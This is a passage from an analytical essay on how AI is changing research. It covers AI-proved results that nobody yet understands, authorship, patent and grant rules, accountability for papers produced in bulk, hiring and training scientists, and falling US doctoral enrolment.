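AI may verify findings faster than people can understand them. Torres mentions that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. If two mathematicians needed three months to understand each one, the whole set would take about 190 years of work. Heidari and Mohseni therefore propose four rules for findings that are verified but not yet understood:

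- **Labelling:** a paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any person can explain why it holds.
- **Dependence:** an argument that relies on such a finding admits it, so that unexplained results don't spread through the literature looking understood.
- **Building understanding:** funders and institutions treat the work of explaining a finding as research, and pay for it and give credit for it.
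- **Priority:** this work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, that many other findings rely on, or that affect which questions people should pursue and what results mean for them.

The Riemann hypothesis would rank high because so much depends on it, since mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming it is true. But its formal proof is very unlikely to be wrong, whereas an unexplained medical result could harm people if it were wrong. A funder that cared only about preventing harm would put the medical result first.

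The label needs more detail than yes or no. By early December, people could explain two of the three main steps of the Riemann proof, so either answer would have misled readers. A list of the parts that nobody can yet explain would be more useful and would show newcomers where to start. Rubinstein's 13 unproved claims already serve as such a list.

A label should also identify which proof the explanation is about. OpenAI announced a result on fluid flow with both a written proof and a computer-checked Lean proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that shows the two proofs don't correspond. A reader could therefore trust the written proof because a computer had checked "the proof", and rely on steps that no computer had checked.

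### Interpretation, repair and exposition

Mathematicians were asking what would be left for them to do even before the Riemann proof. In late October, Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford held a meeting at the Royal Society in London that filled the lecture hall and drew more than 750 people online. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that Green opened the meeting by predicting a possible golden age, but that he also warned that "much of what we value is under threat".

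In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) are optimistic about the role of human mathematicians. They say AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help, and argue that competing with it to prove theorems is the wrong goal. They want mathematicians to care less about who proved what first and more about deep understanding, judgement and communication. Mathematicians would interpret and connect the results that AI produces, repair and formalise the existing literature, and develop new ways to explain and publish mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch propose changes to hiring and training to support this work.

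Published mathematics contains many flaws that need repair. Fukui recounts how the Italian school of algebraic geometry published celebrated theorems between the 1880s and the 1930s on foundations that later mathematicians found unsound. Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, discovered years after publication that one of his important lemmas was wrong. The error went unnoticed because few people check the technical arguments of an author they trust.

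It is less certain that people will do most of this work. Readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's 940 pages within hours, and AI helped write both the shortened Riemann proof and Rubinstein's guide to it. Etingof and Gerovitch admit that AI may eventually become better than people even at formulating and prioritising questions. But they argue that mathematics exists to expand human knowledge and understanding, and that its role in human culture can't continue without mathematicians. That argument supports having people who know and care about mathematics, but it doesn't show that anyone will need them to write the explanations.

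### Objections to putting understanding first

People can die if doctors wait to understand a treatment before using it. If a drug would save 12,000 people a year, a three-month delay would lead to 3,000 deaths. Heidari and Mohseni answer that doctors can use a treatment that has passed clinical trials while researchers work out its mechanism. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still use lithium that way.

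This answer works well once the treatment exists, but less well during the research, because keeping people able to follow every stage may delay the discovery. For such cases, Heidari and Mohseni would let researchers skip the work of understanding if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide on it democratically, the researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for explanation later. But common fatal diseases kill people every day, so much of medical research could meet the standard of exceptional stakes, and a democratic decision for each project would add further delay. Granting the exception in advance to whole classes of research would be more practical. Heidari and Mohseni also argue that humanity's survival may depend on being able to repair or replace the systems it relies on. That is a good reason to maintain expertise somewhere, but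 a weak reason to slow any particular cancer project.

Scientists routinely rely on experts whose work they can't check. Heidari and Mohseni argue that trusting AI is different, because when a chemist trusts a statistician, a person still understands the work and others can question that person. This argument is convincing when an AI's result comes with no explanation, but weaker when the AI can answer questions as well as the statistician could. In that case, the main difference is the statistician's accountability, which is not the same as understanding.

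Even when one person claims to understand a result, the research community doesn't understand it unless others can learn to. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Two leading mathematicians reported a gap they thought no small change could repair, and Mochizuki rejected their reading. His institute's journal published the proof in 2021 after refereeing, but most mathematicians still don't accept it.

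A third objection is that science loses understanding constantly. Few physicists could derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that such knowledge usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, whereas AI can take over a task without any person learning how it works. AI can also take over the checking that would have let people notice the loss. This is a good reason to keep practising important skills, but a much weaker argument about new discoveries. Nobody ever understood the central estimate in the Riemann proof, so no understanding was lost when it arrived. A field should watch for unexplained results and lost skills separately, because it could have many unexplained results and still be as capable as ever, or explain every result with AI's help and gradually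 forget how to work alone.

A final objection is that AI may explain things better than people do. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) is an interactive introduction to the hypothesis that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote at the request of Casey Dunn of Yale. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help. Fukui agrees that AI may well write an excellent account of the Riemann proof, but says the work isn't finished until people can use the ideas. If AI does explain things better, science doesn't need human explainers, but that doesn't show it can do without people who understand.

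Fukui's further reason for wanting such people, that methods reach new problems only through human minds, no longer looks right. Claude helped adapt an old method to the Riemann problem, so AI can carry an idea from one problem to another even if no person has fully absorbed it. People may still notice uses that AI misses, as one person did in the paper on minimum cuts, but better models could remove that advantage.

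### A safeguard and a good in itself

Heidari and Mohseni value understanding partly as a safeguard against AI that is mistaken or has the wrong aims. People who know why a treatment works can better predict when it will fail, and people who could carry on without an AI system are freer to question it. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this reason would count for less if people could verify that AI was reliable and shared their goals.

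Suppose, for illustration, that a new treatment has a 1% chance of having a hidden flaw that would harm 10,000 people, and that research into how the treatment works would reveal half of such flaws. The research would then spare 50 people on average. If better AI and better trials reduced the chance of a flaw to 0.01%, the research would spare an average of half a person, and the money spent on it might do more good elsewhere.

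In pure mathematics, formal proof has already made the safeguard nearly redundant. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Mathematicians still have to read the formal statement, but years of work on the theta lifts would barely increase anyone's confidence that the hypothesis is true.

The case for that work must therefore rest mostly on the value of understanding in itself. On this view, it is valuable for people to see why the primes behave as they do, just as it is valuable to hear a piece of music rather than just own the recording. This would still be true if AI were perfectly reliable. But how much to value that understanding is a matter of judgement, and a funder has to weigh it against other goods.

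Heidari and Mohseni also extend their argument from self-government to understanding, since a society can't contest or correct what it doesn't understand. They think this would matter just as much if AI were reliable. That is probably true for decisions in which people's interests conflict, because a correct finding doesn't settle whose interests should come first. But for these decisions, citizens mostly need to understand what a finding means for them. Self-government is therefore a strong reason to explain consequences widely, and a much weaker reason to have people master every mechanism. For example, a town can debate whether to fluoridate its water if people know the benefits and risks, even if they don't know how fluoride binds to enamel.

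None of these reasons determines how many people have to understand a result. Heidari and Mohseni require a community whose members share the understanding and teach it to the next generation. For the central estimate in the Riemann proof, a few dozen number theorists with good students might be enough. Someone who thinks understanding is good in itself would want more people to have it, but most of those people could get it by reading and wouldn't need to be paid to do research.

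## Taking responsibility for the work

When a published result turns out to be wrong, somebody has to explain what happened, correct the record and, if they were careless, accept a penalty. Journals, patent offices and funders reserve this job for people, however capable AI becomes. Some of their rules require that a person had the idea, while others require only that a person will answer for the work. As AI improves, fewer people will be able to say truthfully that the idea was theirs, but they can still agree to answer for the work.

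### Who can be an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations on authorship. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author has to meet all of them:

1. Contributing substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. Drafting the paper or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.
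3. Approving the final version.
4. Agreeing to be accountable for all of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

Chatbots can't be authors, because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Authors must disclose how they used AI, and under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section added in January 2026, they should name the tool and what they used it for. The publisher Springer has excluded AI from authorship for the same reason. According to *Top 100 Publishers’ Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, its rule was that language models "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria", and the word "currently" leaves open the possibility of a change.

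Journals mostly take authors' word that they qualify for authorship. ICMJE makes authors responsible for deciding who qualifies, and sends disputes to the institution where they did the work. If AI agents did a whole project under a professor's general supervision, the paper would have no legitimate author, because general supervision isn't enough for authorship. But ICMJE doesn't expect editors to judge that. The professor could also read the draft critically, claim to have helped with the design, and sign as its author.

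### Who can be an inventor

US patent law sets a stricter test. Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), an inventor must be a human who conceived the invention. Conceiving it means having "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", complete enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research. A general goal or research plan is not enough.

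A chemist might ask an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme and get one that works. The chemist had the goal, but the AI produced the solution. Under patent office guidance, AI is comparable to laboratory equipment and may generate ideas for an inventor, but the chemist must still have conceived the molecule to qualify as its inventor. The office rejects any application that names an AI as inventor. If the application names the chemist, the office generally presumes that the chemist is the inventor.

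The US patent office's new guidance on inventorship and AI will probably face a harder test in court. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on a warning from the law firm Nixon Peabody, points out that the guidance doesn't bind judges, who have yet to rule on its approach. Lawyers expect companies accused of infringing a patent to argue that no human invented the product.

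An April 2026 ruling makes that argument more dangerous for patent owners. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, the US appeals court for patents held that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if nobody can correct the list. The missing inventor there was a known person whom the owner couldn't find. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes a harder case with AI, where the records show plenty of human activity but not who conceived the invention. The Nixon Peabody warning adds that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including the claims that people did conceive.

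The firm advises identifying a human inventor for every claim and keeping the prompts. A prompt that supplies genetic data from particular patients and asks for genes meeting stated conditions suggests that the AI was carrying out a person's idea. A request to find every possible therapy in a cancer dataset doesn't suggest this, so the owner would need evidence of creative selection or testing by a person afterwards. If there is none, the firm suggests that the owner consider keeping the discovery a trade secret, which would deprive other scientists of it.

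### Who can apply for a grant

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also cares where ideas come from, and since September 2025 it has refused to consider applications if AI substantially developed them or any of their sections. NIH (2025) explains that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It now accepts at most six a year from each investigator, a limit that only 1.3% of applicants exceeded in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025).

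NIH uses software to detect AI-generated text. If NIH finds such text after making an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation and suspend or end the grant. Universities may add their own checks. *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, from the University of California, San Francisco, says that investigators there must certify that the ideas are their own. But detection software examines the wording, so it can miss an AI's idea that an investigator has put into their own words. The rule is therefore most likely to catch careless applicants, including some who had a good idea of their own but let AI write too much of the application.

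The European Research Council (ERC) accepts that applicants use AI to generate ideas, search the literature and revise text. ERC (2023), last updated in March 2026, says that such help doesn't relieve an applicant of "full and sole authorship responsibilities". According to Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation*, the ERC can look for similarities between texts, but its president, Maria Leptin, expects interviews to matter more because applicants have to be able to explain their work.

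The ERC is much stricter with its reviewers. ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids them from using an AI summary in place of reading a proposal, even one generated on their own computer, and from editing a review that AI drafted. They also can't ask AI whether a review they have finished misses anything important. That last ban seems excessive, because AI reviewers often raise real problems that people miss, and a reviewer who has already reached a judgement could consider an extra criticism and still take responsibility for the verdict.

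| Rule | How anyone checks it | What happens as AI does more of the work |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE authorship | Authors' own declarations, and an institution if there is a dispute | Fewer people make the substantial contribution it requires |
| US inventorship | A presumption in favour of the named inventors, until someone challenges them | More inventions have no inventor |
| NIH applications | Detection software and certification | More good ideas become ineligible |
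| ERC applications | Text comparison and interviews | Little changes, as long as applicants can explain and defend their proposals |

### A conference with AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, took the opposite approach to the journals and required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. The people involved in each paper used a four-step scale, from almost entirely human to almost entirely AI, to report AI's share of the work in forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data and writing.

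This shows readers more clearly who did what than a sentence in the acknowledgements. It doesn't make the AI accountable as first author, since an organiser who found invented data could question the AI but would have to penalise the people. Self-reports are also hard to verify. The label that Heidari and Mohseni propose for unexplained results is easier to check, because colleagues can expose a false label by asking questions.

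### What accountability requires

Heidari and Mohseni want a named person to answer for each conclusion as well as each research question, with reasons for accepting it and real authority to reject it. The community must also be able to sanction that person. Each condition prevents a different failure:

- Without a name, a reader who finds an error has nobody to ask.
- A person who can't give reasons can only pass the reader's question back to the AI.
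- Someone without the power to reject a result takes the blame for other people's decisions. A junior researcher whose supervisor insists on submitting every paper the agents produce is in this position.
- If there is no penalty for carelessness, approving everything is the easiest way to do the job.

Existing rules can penalize scientists who don't take responsibility for AI-generated work. NIH (2026) warns that researchers may commit misconduct if they use AI recklessly in ways that depart from accepted practice, and its examples include presenting invented references as real. A scientist who signs papers without reading them could therefore commit misconduct without meaning to deceive anyone.

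To make the reasons easier to test, Heidari and Mohseni propose that papers list the references their authors have read and understood separately from those they have only skimmed, perhaps with AI's help. A reviewer could then ask about any reference on the first list. A laboratory can prepare for such questions by recording, during the project, who made each important choice, which AI proposals they rejected and why. This record would also help show who qualifies as an author and who conceived an invention.

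### Two decision points in an economics system

*HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a group of AI agents for economics research, with two human decisions built into the process. A researcher first names a broad topic, such as the work of rural women in China. The agents inspect the available data and propose research questions, and the researcher picks one or asks for a new batch. The agents then choose a statistical method, run the analysis, and write, review and revise a paper. Finally, the researcher decides whether the paper is credible and interesting enough to finalise. Twelve of 14 trial runs needed no other human intervention.

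The system prepares the researcher well for the first decision. Because the agents looked at the data beforehand, the data and methods could address 87% of their questions, compared with 41% when the same model knew only the dataset's name and the general field. The researcher can therefore spend time deciding which question matters.

The second decision is harder to make responsibly. In the project on rural women, the researcher chose the system's top-ranked question, which was whether education narrows the gap between men's and women's occupations. The final paper was 7,282 words long and used 19,466 of the survey's 57,203 observations. Nobody had to approve that sample before the analysis ran. The AI reviewer raised its score for the paper from 4.6 to 6.5 out of 10 during revision, but it was the same model that had written the paper. The researcher was free to reject the paper but had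 little independent information on which to base a rejection.

A third decision point, where the researcher must approve the sample and method before seeing any results, as in preregistration, would let them defend both later. HLER logs the questions nobody chose and the earlier analyses, so an outsider could see how many attempts preceded a finding. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that logging doesn't prevent selective reporting.

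More checkpoints don't necessarily mean more accountability. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for social science with 53 quality checks and five points where work stops until it meets a minimum standard, for example on citations or ethics. These can catch an invented reference, but passing them isn't a reason to believe a paper's conclusion. Zhang, who used the system while preparing the paper, reviewed and verified the content and took full responsibility for it, which is manageable for one paper.

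### Three hundred papers and one signature

An HLER run takes up to 25 minutes and costs up to $1.50 in model use. If every run succeeded, one computer could produce 300 papers in just over five days for $450.

Suppose that answering for a paper properly takes 15 hours. The responsible person needs one hour to read it, four to read the main sources, six to go through the data and code, and four to see whether the result survives other reasonable assumptions. For 300 papers that comes to 4,500 hours. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year would need two and a half years, with no time for anything else. If they have to finish within a year, the time for each paper depends on how much of their job they can give to it:

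| Time for review in the year | Time per paper | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 hours (two and a half people) | 15 hours | Everything |
| 1,800 hours (one person, full time) | 6 hours | The paper, its main sources and an hour with the code |
| 450 hours (a quarter of one person's time) | 1.5 hours | The paper and a glance at its sources |

In the last row, the person is rubber-stamping, however conscientious they are. AI could shorten the work, but not by enough in this example. If it did all the checking of data and code, each paper would still need nine hours, and a full-time reviewer could answer for 200 papers a year.

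The person could instead check a random sample thoroughly, examining 30 of the 300 papers in 450 hours. If 15 papers had serious errors, the sample would have about an 80% chance of including at least one, so the person would probably learn that something was wrong. But on average it would include only one or two of the 15. Someone who samples can vouch for how often the system makes mistakes, but not for each paper, and the papers should make that clear.

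A numerical limit is easier to enforce than a requirement to read carefully. NIH introduced its cap of six applications to protect its review system and keep competition fair, but the cap also stops investigators from spreading their attention over 40 proposals. A university could similarly limit how many AI-made papers one person may take responsibility for, and raise the limit for anyone who can defend a few of them chosen at random.

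### Could a company or an insurer answer instead?

The argument for keeping people responsible is that whoever takes the blame must have something to lose. A scientist can lose a grant, a job or colleagues' trust, and fear of this encourages care. Heidari and Mohseni note that people can hold an AI system's developers to account. Switching off the system may protect others, but it isn't much of a penalty if the system has nothing it cares about losing.

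A sceptic could reply that the rules protect a profession as much as the public. Organisations already carry much of the responsibility for research. Universities investigate misconduct, and NIH expects both the institution and the research team to take responsibility for an application. A company that sells research done by AI could promise to correct errors and pay for harm. An insurer could cover the cost, and an independent body could certify systems for particular kinds of study and withdraw certification from those that performed badly.

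Some of these arrangements might work better than a signature. Suppose two in every 100 AI-made papers each cause $50,000 of harm. An insurer would have to charge at least $1,000 a paper to break even, which would discourage mass production far more than the $1.50 a run costs now. A company can also compensate an injured patient when a postdoctoral researcher can't. The insurer might ask for human review only where it reduced claims, so reviewers would be kept for their performance.

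Paying compensation meets only part of a scientist's responsibility. An insurer can pay a patient without finding out why the trial went wrong, and a company may prefer paying to admitting a mistake in public. Other researchers need an explanation and a correction, especially if they have built on the result. A company could provide both, but for now it would need employees who understand the work well enough to explain it and have the authority to retract it. The human role would then move from the laboratory to the company, and might require far fewer people. That role could disappear only if an AI system could reliably answer questions about its work and correct its own record, and if the people affected accepted the remedies available when it failed.

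The sceptic's argument is stronger against rules about who had the idea. If AI conceives a promising drug, a company may be ready to take responsibility for every trial and injury but be unable to patent the molecule. It might then decide that the trials aren't worth paying for. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) notes that US law bars AI from being named as an inventor even when it makes a patentable contribution, so describing such a discovery honestly endangers the patent. NIH similarly rejects an AI-developed proposal even if the applicant understands it completely and would carry it out well. A funder that wants someone to answer for the work could ask applicants to do so in an interview, and keep a limit on the number of applications.

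## Training, hiring and paying scientists

### When a paper no longer shows what its author can do

Universities hire scientists based largely on their papers. This worked because few people could write a good paper without the skills the job required. Drawing on the mathematician Terence Tao, Brune and van Erven (2026) write in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* that journals, careers, prizes and doctoral programmes developed to reward correct proofs of hard results when these were scarce, and that proofs are now abundant.

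Suppose half the applicants for a post are strong, and that before AI, 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones had a good paper. An applicant with a good paper then had an 80% chance of being strong. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 85%, the chance falls to 53%, so the committee learns almost nothing from a good paper.

Committees that keep counting papers also push applicants to publish before their work is clear. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, reports that monthly preprints have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields of mathematics. Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, used AI to solve a significant open problem in queueing theory, then spent three weeks with an adviser making the proof clear and began to worry during that time that someone else would publish first. Applicants who skip this step can solve more problems,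 and once some do, the others have to follow or fall behind. Harlev calls this a prisoner's dilemma and wants hiring committees to change their job advertisements in the current hiring season, without waiting for the whole field to agree.

Mathematicians disagree about how much credit an AI-assisted theorem should earn. Etingof and Gerovitch would value it as highly as one proved without AI, because they think committees should assess mathematicians, not where their theorems came from. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would give no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would then go to contributions such as choosing the problem, making the decisive observation or creating a concept.

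Guo's rule rewards what is scarce, but it is hard to apply. A committee could try the problem on a current model, but a well-posed problem already contains much of the human contribution. Each new model would also reduce the credit an applicant gets for past work. Etingof and Gerovitch avoid both difficulties, but they would give full credit for a theorem that took one prompt. This matters less under their proposal, because theorems would count for little in the decision.

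### Hiring by conversation

Etingof and Gerovitch want committees to rely far more on talks, interviews and sustained mathematical discussion. They would still consider recommendation letters from people who know the applicant well. Heidari and Mohseni would have committees read a few works the applicant chooses and judge them on the importance of the question and the clarity of the explanation. They would also give weight to mentoring, measured by former trainees' later independent work, because a supervisor can easily inflate a count of joint papers.

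An applicant could use AI to prepare for a conversation with the committee, but this is less of a problem than it is with papers. Someone who has studied an AI's proof until they can answer unexpected questions about it understands the proof, and the committee is testing for that understanding.

Interviewing applicants takes time. If 300 people apply and three examiners spend an hour with each, that is 900 hours, or half a year of work for one person. Giving each applicant a 20-minute call with one examiner would take 100 hours and could produce a shortlist. Interviews also favour confident speakers and people who share the examiners' first language or background. A department can limit this bias by asking everyone the same opening questions and having examiners score the answers separately before they discuss them.

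An employer should decide which ability it is testing. A scientist who will supervise AI agents needs to work well with them. An applicant could therefore spend an hour on a problem with AI and another hour defending the result without it. Some people will do well in only one of the two.

### Examining students

In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, Glickenstein (2026) would keep qualifying exams, oral exams and dissertation defences but add tests of judgement to each. In an oral exam, students might explain why a definition is natural, where the proof uses a certain assumption, what fails without it and what they would try next. Heidari and Mohseni suggest having students carry out an analysis live and criticise a paper they haven't seen before.

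Etingof and Gerovitch would also no longer require a thesis to contain the first proof of a result, because a student could show originality by connecting or synthesising ideas. They propose small laboratories in which a group first discusses a problem without AI and takes notes. The faculty leader then asks AI to respond to the notes, and the students divide up the response to study and check it.

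There is some evidence that supervised exams pick out people who have kept learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website where nobody enforces a ban on AI, from 2018 to 2025. It compared their practice records with the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results are consistent with these contests admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practice. The study was observational, so other differences between the programmers could explain part of the result.

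### What happened when programmers learned with AI

Heidari and Mohseni propose that beginners do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they can do and judge them independently. Those parts include choosing questions, reading the main literature, carrying out methods, finding the cause of errors and interpreting results. Senior colleagues would decide when a student is competent, and the student could then hand over more work to AI. The rule is not mainly about using AI as a tutor.

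*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment from Anthropic with 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and retrieving records while handling missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete answer if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

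Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance, although everyone in it completed both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how.

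Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
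| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people in the last three rows scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how they worked, so the curious ones might have learned more however they used AI. Still, the table suggests that beginners don't need a complete ban. A supervisor could let them ask AI for explanations but forbid them to paste in its code.

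The experiment tested at most 35 minutes of learning, mostly by people with years of programming experience, and the quiz came straight afterwards, so it can't show what happens over a five-year doctorate. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), this is hard to find out because controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while the data that companies collect on AI use cover many people but show them using skills rather than acquiring them. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

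Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also show that a ban on AI is hard to enforce. In one, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so, and in the next, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. A doctoral programme that relies on students' promises not to use AI should expect similar violations. Regular live exams would show whether students can do the work without AI. The examiner should come from outside the student's laboratory, because a supervisor who needs results has a reason to declare the student competent early.

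### Fewer new doctoral students, mostly for other reasons

The number of new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health at American universities fell by 9.9% between 2024 and 2025, according to *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) by NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science. The total number of doctoral students rose by 0.9% because earlier, larger intakes were still studying. These figures alone do not show that AI caused the fall in new students.

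According to 周 (2026), in *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？*, the number of new US doctoral students on temporary visas fell by 16.2%, from 23,756 to 19,915, while the number who are citizens or permanent residents fell by 4.4%. Visa holders therefore account for about three quarters of the total decline.

Money explains much of the rest. Miller and Smith, in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, report that 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than a year earlier. Applications from abroad fell by 21%, but domestic applications rose by 3%, and the universities admitted fewer domestic students anyway. Miller and Smith blame uncertain federal funding. They work for the universities' association, which lobbies for that funding, but other evidence points the same way:

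- Knott (2026), in *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants*, reports that the National Institutes of Health made nearly 12% fewer awards in the 2026 fiscal year than in the year before President Trump took office.
- AIP, the American Institute of Physics, estimated that 7% to 9% fewer students would start graduate physics in autumn 2025. Heads of department had expected restrictions on federal grants to be a major cause.
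- The Transmitter's *Amid uncertainty, U.S. graduate neuroscience programs adapt* (2026) surveyed 50 programme directors, for whom finding laboratories to take new students was a major concern.

The National Science Foundation's budget fell by only 0.9% in 2026, 周 notes, but the administration has proposed cutting it by more than half in 2027. Even if that cut never happens, the prospect of it will make universities cautious about admitting students they may have to support for six years.

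None of this rules out an effect of AI. Weak hiring of new graduates could even raise applications, because people often stay at university when jobs are scarce. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (Powell, 2026) describes a survey in which fewer young researchers planned to work in universities and more doubted the value of a doctorate, but this too came amid changes to funding and visas.

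Researchers could isolate AI's effect on enrolment by comparing fields that rely equally on federal grants and foreign students but differ in how much of their work AI can do. If enrolment fell by 10% in field ecology and 16% in a similarly funded computational field, the extra six percentage points would be a first estimate of that effect. Enrolment figures also don't cover jobs after the doctorate. NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* shows postdoctoral appointments still growing in 2024, but AI could do far less research then. New appointments of postdocs, lecturers and industrial researchers in 2026 and 2027, broken down by field, would be better evidence of whether AI is replacing scientists.

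### Spinners and weavers

The Transmitter compares science with the textile trade and suggests that AI may hurt some scientists while helping others. Machines took over spinning in the 1760s, and hand spinners lost their living. Weavers still worked by hand, and the supply of cheap yarn increased demand for them, drawing new people into the trade. That boom ended when power looms arrived in the early 1800s.

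In this comparison, pure mathematicians resemble the spinners, because AI may soon do everything they do in a fraction of the time. Experimental biologists resemble the weavers, because AI supplies them with hypotheses and analyses, which makes their lab work more valuable until robots can do it equally well. The essay does not predict whether that will take 30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks.

The weavers' boom depended on customers who would buy more cloth. Suppose AI cuts the human work behind a result from 100 hours to ten. Scientists will have more work in total only if society pays for more than ten times as many results. One speaker in *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about mathematics departments, hopes that demand for human expertise will grow in this way, and another replies that it depends on the demand. The main customer in American biology is the federal government,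 which is awarding fewer grants. Jobs for university biologists might therefore not grow, even if AI makes each of them more productive, while drug companies could hire more.

Mathematicians also have protection that spinners lacked. Many earn part of their salary by teaching, and Etingof and Gerovitch point out that students kept coming to lectures long after excellent free ones appeared online. Some posts also have endowments that universities can't spend on anything else. These are reasons to expect the number of posts to change slowly, but they protect people who already have a post more than people still looking for one.

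Weavers who entered the trade at the height of the boom had the least time to profit from it, and students training as scientists could face the same problem. High demand for laboratory scientists in 2028 would be a good reason to take a laboratory job that year, but not to begin six years of training for one.

### Money, prestige and meaningful work

Braverman argues that people who say research mathematics is finished are often making two complaints, one that society wastes money on academic mathematicians and the other about their social prestige. Braverman thinks outsiders rarely press the complaint about money seriously, though public-spirited mathematicians often accept it. The United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians, roughly twice the number of general and operations managers in one small part of its paper trade.

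If each mathematician cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $1.6 billion, or less than $5 per American, and part of that pays for teaching. The sum is small for a country, but that alone doesn't make it well spent. The argument from low cost would also be much weaker for biomedical research, which costs far more. Braverman justifies the spending by arguing that a society needs numerate people throughout government and industry to stay in charge of its machines. That justifies teaching a great deal of mathematics, but it is less clear how many of the teachers have to do research.

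Prestige matters to careers even when salaries are safe. Many people chose mathematics hoping to be the first to prove something important. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley in September, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Ken Ono, who left academia for an AI company, told about 150 students and staff that the students might be graduating into a profession that no longer exists. The audience reacted with anger and frustration. Etingof and Gerovitch are more cheerful about losing individual glory, because competition over who proved what has caused a lot of conflict.

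The computer scientist Julian Togelius makes the related objection that automating research takes meaningful work away from researchers. On this view, scientists lose something valuable even if science speeds up and nobody's pay falls.

One reply is that society funds research for its results, and a patient waiting for a cancer drug has a stronger claim than a scientist who would have enjoyed discovering it. This is convincing for medicine but less so for pure mathematics, where delay seldom harms anyone.

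People can keep doing research for pleasure, just as they still play music when they could listen to recordings, but a hobby can't restore the meaning that came from being needed. Quanta Magazine quotes Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Interpreting AI's results might restore some of that meaning for people who enjoy explaining as much as discovering.

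Togelius's objection also applies where scientists keep their jobs. In the Ginkgo experiment on making proteins, GPT-5 designed the mixtures and formed the hypotheses while people prepared ingredients and loaded machines. A laboratory that assigns every task to the cheapest capable worker may leave its scientists with the dullest tasks. It could reserve some design work for them. This would slow research slightly, but the laboratory might recover some of the lost time because good scientists would be less likely to leave.

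### A doctorate from 2027 to 2032

A 23-year-old who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 might finish in 2032. Two forecasts from November 2026 differ widely on what AI will be able to do by then. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil, in the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation.

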